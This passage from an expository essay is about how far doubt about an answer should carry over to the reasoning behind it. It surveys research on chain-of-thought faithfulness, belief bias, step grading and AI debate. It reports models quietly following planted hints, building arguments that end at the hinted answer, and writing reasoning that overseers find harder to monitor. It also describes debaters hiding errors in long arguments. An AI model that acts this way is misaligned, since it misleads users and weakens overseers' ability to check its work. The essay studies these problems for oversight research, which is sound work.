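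Mayo's alternative to Dorling's solution centers on this kind of checking. In her view, a claim has good evidence only if it has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. She illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much starlight bends as it passes the sun. Einstein's theory predicted twice as much bending as Newton's, and the main results supported Einstein. The physicist Oliver Lodge had a personal reason to defend Newton, because he believed that space was filled with a medium called the ether and hoped to communicate through it with his dead son Raymond. On Dorling's method, Lodge's strong belief in Newton's theory could have made him almost certain that something other than the sun's gravity had bent the light.

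But Mayo points out that neither Lodge nor Newton's other defenders treated the result itself as evidence for their alternative explanations. They looked for independent evidence and exposed their proposals to criticism. According to one proposal, the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a sharp drop in temperature that nobody had observed. Einstein's supporters had to meet the same standard. One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's prediction, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed a mirror distorted by the sun's heat. The team's notes recorded a serious change of focus, and Newton's defenders couldn't fault the explanation.

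A good test can change degrees of belief dramatically, so Mayo goes too far in concluding that they have nothing to do with where the blame belongs. Suppose the scientist who was left with 0.78 for H and 0.13 for A now tests A separately, and gets a result 20 times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Her credence in A rises to 0.75, and her credence in H falls to about 0.23. Had she started with a credence of 0.999 in H, the same two results would have left it at about 0.97. That could be reasonable if she had overwhelming evidence for H. Without such evidence, her original confidence was the mistake, and she could be stubborn despite following Bayes' theorem perfectly.

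If the camping trip makes Ted suspect his phone is wrong, he can check other thermometers on his way to work. If three of them also show −30°C, he could insist that they are all broken, but it would be more reasonable to trust them.

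## Whether an AI system's answer depends on its stated reasoning

When Ted doubts his record, he can remember what he based it on, because he looked at his phone and thought about past winters. Someone who doubts an AI system's answer often has only text to examine. Systems built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge numbers of examples) commonly write out steps before they answer. These steps aren't always what led the system to its answer, even though they look like premises for it.

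An AI system's stated reasoning is both an argument for its answer and a report of how it reached that answer. Readers can check whether the argument's steps are true and support the answer. The report is faithful if it is accurate. The argument, not the report, matters to someone who doubts the answer. If the steps entail the answer, she must doubt that they are all true, whether or not the system used them. Doubt about a step always weakens the argument, but it casts doubt on how the system got its answer only if the system used that step. In Audi's terms, the answer depends positively on the steps only if the report of them is faithful.

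### One answer, four cases

A mother asks an AI system what two adults and three children will pay at a museum where adults pay £12 and children pay half. She adds that her brother thinks the total is £42. The system answers £42, which is correct. Suppose that it writes one of two sets of steps:

- *Sound:* Two adults pay £24, three children pay £18, and £24 + £18 = £42.
- *Unsound:* Two adults pay £24, three children pay £16, and £24 + £16 = £42.

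Either set of sums is faithful if the system got its answer by doing them, and unfaithful if the system copied the brother's figure and would have copied a different one just as readily. The mother might doubt the total because she remembers paying less last year, or doubt the step about the children's tickets.

| Steps | If she doubts the £42 | If she doubts the step about the children |
|---|---|---|
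| Sound and faithful | She has to doubt some step, but checking the steps should remove her doubt. | She should doubt the £42 too, until she has checked the step, because the system got its answer from it. |
| Sound but unfaithful | She has to doubt some step, and checking them should again remove her doubt. | She can't rely on the argument for now, but the £42 is still as trustworthy as her brother. |
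| Unsound but faithful | She has to doubt some step, and she will find the two mistakes that produced the answer. | She should doubt the £42, which is right only because the two mistakes cancel out. |
| Unsound and unfaithful | She has to doubt some step, and she will find two mistakes, but neither explains the answer. | She loses the argument but gains no reason to distrust her brother's figure. |

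The mother can check whether the steps are sound by doing the sums, but she can't tell whether they are faithful by reading them, because the text is the same either way. To find out, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes. If the researcher corrected only the addition in the unsound steps, a system that relied on it would answer £40, while a system that had copied the brother would still answer £42. If the researcher instead changed the brother's guess to £50, the copying system would answer £50. Most experiments on faithfulness make one of these two kinds of change.

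Readers who can't check an AI system's reasoning steps have to rely on the system to get them right. A wrong answer therefore gives these readers some reason to distrust everything else the system wrote, including true steps, just as one false statement makes a witness less credible.

Researchers don't always distinguish soundness from faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of test cases, classifies steps as unfaithful if they justify an answer that was already fixed or if they contain logical gaps. A gap makes the steps unsound, but they could still accurately report a process with the same gap. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether a person can follow the steps and whether the steps contain everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. These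 are good measures of the argument, but the sound steps about the museum would also score highly if the system had copied the brother.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they planted cues in the prompts, for instance by arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The cues influenced the models' answers to a set of hard reasoning tasks but never appeared in the reasoning steps the models wrote.

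In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young, the stated reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

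Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the stated reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained very little of the difference.

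The steps acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. When the prompt claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged this only 35.5% of the time. The figure was 53.9% for an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor and 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An unmentioned helpful hint is especially hard to notice because the answer is probably right and the steps may be sound.

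The exact percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, almost twice as often as in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted more responses as acknowledgements. The choice of judge can make just as much difference. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses, but 98.9% under a method combining keywords with three other models. Some answers might also have changed to the hinted option by chance, and Young's method would wrongly count these as unfaithful if the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

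Which text people read also matters, because many systems produce a long working text and then a shorter explanation for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the explanations. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a user who read only its explanations would have had no way to learn that the hint had affected the answer.

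### Unfaithful reasoning under ordinary questions

Most questions don't contain planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful steps by asking models the same question in both directions. For example, they asked whether one film came out later than another, then asked again with the films swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes. They put 4,834 such pairs to models from six developers, asking each question ten times.

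A model's answers to a pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if they met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question had to lean towards yes or no, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful answers to 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 to 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 0.04% (two pairs). All three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

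In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the latitudes of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave the wrong answer to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. The premise about continents is easy to refute. But if a bias towards "no" produced the answer, the answer did not come from that premise, and the model might support it with a different argument once the premise is refuted.

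Arcuschin and colleagues admit they haven't proved that a model's lean toward an answer comes before its reasoning. Rewording a question could change which facts the model retrieves, and so change its answer. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs differed only in the facts cited, which a difference in retrieval might explain. In a median of 18%, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only its argument, so retrieval can't be the reason.

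They also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for students. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had to find every *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then said that after a "careful examination" only *n* = 1 worked. The answer was correct, but its written steps contained no such examination. When asked about that step in a separate conversation, the same model classified it as obviously invalid. The claim about a careful examination looks like a false report. But the model may really have reached its answer by generalizing from one failed example, in which case that part of its stated reasoning is unsound but faithful.

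A model can also give right answers with wrong steps when nothing in its training encouraged this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on grade-school mathematics. One model had learned only from valid steps, yet 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid steps. Other models, trained on steps swapped between unrelated problems, solved 82% of problems like those in their training without ever writing valid steps, so their answers evidently didn't depend on the steps being right.

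For this reason, Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using stated reasoning to discount bad answers rather than to certify good ones. Even so, a false step in the reasoning removes the argument for an answer, but it shows that the answer is unreliable only if the answer depended on that step or if the mistake is a sign of a wider problem.

### Changing the steps

Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning by interfering with the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's steps short after each sentence and made it answer at that point. If the answer stops changing long before the steps end, the later steps probably didn't produce it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their other tests: inserting mistakes into the steps, rephrasing the steps, and replacing them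 with meaningless filler. According to Young, the steps affected the answers of the Claude models they tested much more on some tasks than on others.

Lanham and colleagues point out that steps written after an answer is fixed can still be faithful. The museum system might have added up the ticket prices internally, reached £42 and then accurately described what it had done. Its answer would depend on the sums themselves rather than the written description of them, so a doubt about those sums would still be a reason to doubt the answer.

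Models often settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to read a model's likely answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, these programs could identify the final answer much earlier than another model that read only the text. The gap was widest on easy questions that mainly required recall. On difficult science questions, they found what they call genuine reasoning. Passages where the model backtracked or reported a sudden insight occurred almost exclusively in responses where its internal activity also shifted sharply, so these passages reflected real changes inside the model.

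Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a wrong step affects what follows. They took a model's correct solution to a problem, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
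|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

A false step usually did not change Gemma's answer in school mathematics, where it was right 86.5% of the time even without help. Gemma relied on its steps much more in the hard reasoning tasks, where its normal accuracy was 57.9%. The kind of corruption hardly mattered overall. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on difficult arithmetic, but only 3.9% of the time in school mathematics. Jia and Mu's scoring probably exaggerates the figures for hard reasoning. Human checks of a random sample put Gemma's rate there at 24% rather than 44%, which was still higher than on the easier tasks.

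A wrong answer that uses the false step is good evidence that the answer depended on it. A right answer is weaker evidence that the answer didn't depend on that step, because sometimes the model pointed out the mistake in writing and corrected it, and an answer reached that way can depend heavily on the written steps, including the correction. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably measure how often this happened, because the proportion varied enormously with the instructions they gave the judge. DeepSeek's figures may therefore be low because it tends to check its work, rather than because its answers don't depend on its written steps.

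These percentages also don't measure how likely an answer is to be wrong when a reader finds a mistake in the steps. Jia and Mu inserted mistakes into solutions that had been going well. A mistake that a model makes on its own may be a sign that the problem is too hard for it, which would be a reason to doubt the answer even if the answer didn't depend on the faulty step.

Editing the text has another drawback: a model that reads an altered step may change its answer to fit, even if it hadn't relied on the original step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore altered the model's internal activity instead. Their puzzles used invented words and required two to six lookups, such as finding the *r* of X and then the *s* of the result. For each step, they recorded the internal activity of a model that had written a different result, then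 copied that activity into the original run where the step appeared. They could work out in advance what the answer would be if the model was using that step.

Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched to exactly the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases when researchers copied internal activity into its reasoning steps, compared with 11.3% when they copied it into a random place. Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, so ordinary editing experiments may exaggerate how much a model relies on its steps. The gap between the two methods was about 20 percentage points on the shortest puzzles and 7 on the longest.

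The still smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps in 68.4% of cases when a puzzle took two lookups, but in only 29.7% when it took six. This counts against the idea that models rely more on their steps as tasks get harder. The two experiments used different tasks and tests, and both involved small models, so it is too early to assume that difficulty always has the same effect.

Other experiments indicate which part of the steps an answer depends on. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3 models questions and passages containing the evidence. Replacing the answer named in the steps with a wrong one made 40% to 64% of the correct final answers incorrect. Deleting the step closest to the key evidence made only 5% to 16% incorrect. The models could make up for a missing step by consulting the passages, but the final answer still seems to have depended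 more on a conclusion already named in the steps than on the premise meant to support it.

Chemistry models gave a similar result. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) falsified claims about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts, in the models' reasoning steps. This barely changed the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, whereas falsifying the same information in the question lowered it roughly a hundred times as much. But replacing all the steps changed about 30% of the answers that had been correct. So an answer can depend on its steps as a whole even if doubting one claim in them gives little reason to doubt the answer.

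### When a model can't do without the steps

Written steps should matter most when a model can't reach the answer without them. The museum system might add up five tickets internally, but it would probably need written steps to plan a week's bookings for a whole school. On this view, the figures in many experiments are low because the questions were easy for the models, so they are little guide to harder work.

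Models also differ in how much their answers depend on their reasoning steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 leading models. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained specifically to reason, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

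The best recent evidence on current models comes from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), which extends a 2025 experiment by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues that tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues gave eleven models graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer correctly, along with one of two kinds of hint. A simple hint named a wrong answer, while a complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model had to work out to find which wrong answer was meant.

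All eleven models chose the wrong answer more often when they saw the simple hint, and many did so without mentioning it. To allow for chance, Dhoot and colleagues subtracted how often each model chose the same wrong answer with no hint. By this measure, GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than chance, but complex ones only 5 points more. Most other models were also close to chance on complex hints. Claude Opus 4.8 followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always disclosed them in its reasoning steps.

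This supports the view that stated reasoning is more informative when the answer is harder to reach. But Dhoot and colleagues concede that the models might have been able to decode a complex hint without writing out their reasoning, and been less likely to follow it after reasoning about it in writing. Difficulty may also differ between models. Written steps improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication by at most 12 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by 44 to 56. So an experiment on one model doesn't establish which tasks another can do without written steps.

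Reasoning steps can be informative even when the model doesn't need them to reach its answer. In a wider set of tests, the models often mentioned the hint even when they could have decoded it without writing anything. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit. Their study of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, indicates that training can either encourage or discourage such openness. After an early stage, the model often derived the correct answer, noted that the hint contradicted it and openly switched to the hinted answer. After a later stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument that ended at the hinted answer. The study covered one model family and one set of questions, so it doesn't establish a general pattern.

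Newer models won't necessarily have more informative reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that its stated reasoning was less useful to overseers for detecting problems.

### Leaving out a cause

A juror believes a witness partly because of her confident manner, but he explains his verdict by mentioning only what she said. He has left out a cause, but he may still have had the reasons he gives. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a similar objection to tests with hints in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A language model's answer results from a vast number of simultaneous calculations, too many for any short text to list. In their view, steps that omit a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

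The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models. When a hint had changed the answer, at least 80% of the reports did not mention it. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful reports. Replacing the whole report with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also altered the model so that it "unlearned" one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reports that they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

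Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times. If a model leaves out a hint only because it has to be selective, some of its reports should mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 reports from the model Gemma-3-4b mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the reports are incomplete. But if each report had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A person who asked once would then get a report that leaves out the hint 87% of the time.

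They reply that for two other kinds of hint, the figure barely rose with more attempts, which they think random variation wouldn't explain. But random variation could explain this if each report is very unlikely to mention those hints. If the chance were 0.1% per report, even a set of 16 reports would include a mention less than 2% of the time.

Their best evidence comes from a method called causal mediation analysis, which separates two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It can do so directly, or by changing the steps, which then affect the answer. They compared combinations of prompts and steps:

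direct effect = P(hinted answer, given the hint and the original steps) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the original steps)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and the steps written under the hint) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the original steps)

In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning steps raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the steps the model wrote with the hint present raises it to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25. Those steps steer the model towards the hinted answer even though they never mention the hint.

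Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models when the hint was a professor's opinion, and in several tests on larger models. Some of their other results are less secure because the model they used to detect mentions of a hint caught only 31% of them, so some reports they counted as silent may have mentioned the hint. But when they repeated the tests with the three dots and the unlearned steps on reports that contained no words from the hint, they got much the same results.

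Their objection shows that a model's stated steps can affect its answer even when they don't mention a hint it used. The hint can influence the steps, which then influence the answer. A doubt about one of those steps is then a reason to doubt the answer, as it would be in a faithful report. But correcting the step may not correct the answer, because the hint can lead the model to another argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the museum system had done its own sums but adjusted them to fit the brother's guess. If told that three children pay £18, not £16, it might make a different mistake and reach the same total. To judge whether that total was reliable, the mother would need to know that her brother's guess had influenced it, even if the system had really used every sum it reported.

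## How people and models judge reasoning when they doubt the answer

If £42 sounds too expensive to the mother, she may judge the system's sums more harshly than if the total had sounded right. Doubting an answer is a good reason to look for a faulty step, but it can also make people see faults that aren't there, just as confidence in an answer can make them overlook real ones. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

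### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested students with syllogisms, arguments whose two premises relate three categories. One of them was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

This argument is valid, but most people doubt its conclusion. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives an equally valid argument for a believable conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Drawing that conclusion from the original premises would be invalid, because those premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

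Most of the students read the premises in short passages about current affairs. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage of conclusions they accepted in three experiments.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
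| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions just as often when the argument was invalid as when it was valid. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

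Someone who doubts that any cigarettes are non-addictive can accept the argument as valid and doubt the premise that all addictive things are expensive. Many students instead judged the argument invalid. Disbelief in a conclusion is sometimes good evidence against an inference, because an argument with premises known to be true and a false conclusion must be invalid. Bad arguments often have true conclusions, so a believable conclusion is much weaker evidence that an argument is valid. The students therefore made their worst mistakes about conclusions they did not doubt.

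In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for why validity affects people's judgments more when a conclusion is unbelievable. One is that people check the logic only if they dislike the conclusion. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, and accept believable conclusions that the premises allow but do not prove. Evans and colleagues found little support for the first explanation when they asked students to think aloud. Students who began with the conclusion went on to discuss the premises in 31% of problems with unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those with believable ones, a difference too small to explain the results.

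When students thought aloud about valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, those who started from the premises rejected the arguments 30% of the time, compared with 70% for those who mentioned only the conclusion. Careful reasoners may simply be more likely to start from the premises, so this difference doesn't prove that reading the premises first makes people fairer.

Psychologists later disputed whether believability affects people's reasoning or only their readiness to say "valid". Suppose a reader forms an impression of each argument's strength and says "valid" when that impression passes a threshold. On average, valid arguments seem one standard deviation stronger to her than invalid ones. With a low threshold for believable conclusions, she might accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. With a higher threshold for unbelievable conclusions, she might accept 50% and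 16%. The gap between the acceptance rates grows from 24 percentage points to 34, although she can tell valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases.

In the third experiment, the gaps were 24 and 47 points. A shift in the threshold could explain even this difference if impressions of valid arguments varied more than impressions of invalid ones. Four percentages can't rule that out, so Dube, Rotello and Heit also asked people how confident they were in each judgment. They concluded in 2010 that belief bias was a change in people's readiness to accept arguments. Klauer and Kellen challenged their analysis in 2011, and in 2013 Trippas, Handley and Verde reported that believability did affect accuracy on complex syllogisms, though not on simple ones. If readiness is the whole explanation, a doubter can still distinguish good arguments from bad ones, but she sets too high a standard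 for arguments whose conclusions she doubts.

### Belief bias in language models

Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that the content of a problem affects language models' reasoning much as it affects people's. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did better when logic agreed with intuition. But they were more accurate about formal structure than about whether a conclusion was plausible in ordinary language, the reverse of the human tendency.

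*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the source of the bias in the models' internal representations. If a model represents validity and plausibility in similar ways, it may judge an argument invalid partly because the conclusion sounds unlikely. When a reader doubts a conclusion and asks a model to check the argument because she doesn't trust her own judgment, the model's answer may then repeat her bias while appearing to be an independent opinion.

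*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) introduced a large set of Japanese syllogisms with valid reasoning and unbelievable conclusions. Such problems can show that a model rejects valid arguments. However, a model that labeled every argument valid would get them all right, so a test also needs invalid arguments to show whether the model can distinguish the two. The four types of problem that Evans and colleagues used include both valid and invalid arguments.

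### Grading answers and grading steps

Developers often train models by rewarding right answers, which are easy to check when the correct answer is known. This can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding answers with rewarding individual steps on school mathematics problems. Both methods produced about the same proportion of right answers, but models needed feedback on their steps, or a learned substitute for it, to reason correctly. The best methods reduced the share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning from 14% to 3.4%.

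A year later, Lightman and colleagues trained one grader on people's judgments of each step of a solution, and another on final answers alone. They used each grader to choose among many attempted solutions to harder mathematics problems. The step grader's choices had the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the answer grader's.

Right answers still come with faulty steps, even from the model trained only on valid steps. Grading answers can also hide differences in the quality of non-mathematical reasoning. *MM-OPERA* (2025) asked models to find associations between things, and compared grading the answers with grading the steps on the same 100 lines of reasoning. Two models could both score 4 for their answers but 1.3 and 1.8 for their steps.

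In the ProcessBench test of December 2024, graders look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, if there is one. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that when ordinary reasoning models do this job, changing a few words of the instructions could move a model's score by three or four points, and that models sometimes solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution. A grader that solves the problem itself resembles the students who started from the conclusion. If its own answer is wrong, it may reject a sound solution because that solution reaches a different answer.

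A grader who knows that an answer is wrong should be more suspicious of each step. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 3% chance of containing a mistake, and any mistake leads to a wrong answer. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the grader learns that the answer is wrong, the chance that any particular step contains a mistake rises from 3% to about 11% (0.03/0.26). This adjustment is reasonable for a step she can't check, but it would be a bias if it changed her verdict on "3 × £6 = £18", which she can check without knowing the total.

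To test graders for this bias, researchers could give them the same steps with either a right or a wrong final answer attached, but they would have to control for other biases that affect step grading. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was too harsh on long steps and on those near the end of a solution. In the last fifth of solutions, it approved steps that merely restated something 43.9 percentage points less often than it should have. Such steps often summarise the answer, and the model may have penalised them for repetition or for relying on earlier steps. In the first fifth, it approved steps that checked earlier work 13.7 points more often than it should have. A grader could therefore appear to mark steps down because of the final answer when it was responding to their position in the solution.

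Model judges can also be too lenient when they assess outcomes. In *OSReward* (2026), models judged whether AI systems had completed tasks on a computer. Two-thirds of all errors were accepting an incomplete task as a success, and this was the most common mistake for every judge tested. So we can't assume that model judges are generally too strict or too lenient.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even a fair and skilled judge cannot evaluate some arguments. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer directly. Two systems defend different answers and break their claims into smaller ones until they reach a disputed point that a person can settle. Proponents hope that a false answer must rest on a false claim, and that an honest opponent will lead the judge to it.

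In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this hope had failed in experiments with human debaters. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters knew the argument contained an error, but neither knew where, so the honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime. Suppose the dishonest debater insists that it is prime, divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but no known method could find the factor in a reasonable time. The honest debater is certain that the conclusion is false, but if she thinks each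 range is equally likely to contain the factor, she gives each premise a credence of 0.99. The historian is in a similar position with her own book, but here an opponent has created it deliberately. A judge who checks ten ranges at random has only a 10% chance of choosing the one with the factor.

The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard, so her failure to find the factor proves nothing. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to be a problem in practice. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments can also depend on a long series of steps. In the physics debates, a debater could build a misleading argument by repeatedly choosing claims that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and about 50% likely to be true if it were wrong. Each claim seemed relevant and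 plausible, and the false ones eventually gave the debater enough to defend a false answer.

Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest expert may have to give an argument different from her own reasoning, because her confidence may be justified by years of experience that she can't turn into steps a layperson could check. So a judge can't assume an argument is dishonest just because it isn't how the debater reached her answer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single error, or robust enough to survive several, like the survey argument for "at least 600 Democrats".

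### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which nobody has to find the error. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and divides her case for it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how probable the answer is and how probable each subclaim is. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human judge can settle. In the last round, Alice's reward is:

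direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. The verdict is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives the answer a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. If the next round is the last and Alice says that one of the subclaims' probabilities is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. If she could find the false subclaim, she could gain by pointing to it. But Bob may use somewhat more computing power than Alice and can consult a copy of her, so he could find it too and lower its probability in advance.

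Bob might also try to cheat by giving Alice's true answer a probability of 0.2. He would then have to explain why he doubts it. If he gives low probabilities to true subclaims, Alice can pursue one until the judge confirms it. If he gives them accurate probabilities, they conflict with his 0.2, and Alice earns a reward for exposing the inconsistency. The rewards available grow each round, so a late success more than makes up for her earlier losses.

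However, the uncertainty bound lets Bob doubt the answer while being only slightly unfair to each subclaim. If the answer depends on all ten subclaims, he can give each a probability of 0.92. Their uncertainties then add up to 0.8, which is enough to justify his probability of 0.2 for the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the claim they support has at most a ρ × ε chance, where ρ is a fixed number.

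The uncertainty bound implies that every argument with ten subclaims meets this condition when ρ is 10. More robust arguments meet it with a smaller ρ. For example, if two-thirds of all studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4. A smaller ρ matters because the number of debates needed to train the systems grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is about 1,000 for a ρ of 4 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10.

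Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a positive reward against any Bob if she has a stable argument and knows the correct answer to every subclaim it uses. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without vastly more computing power than hers. The second result doesn't require stability, so Bob can resist a false argument even if Alice has deliberately made it fragile.

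The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge will reach the right verdict in every debate. It also relies on the human judge being right about the final subclaim. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the right answers, so ordinary training would have to find him another way. Bob's computing needs also rise steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

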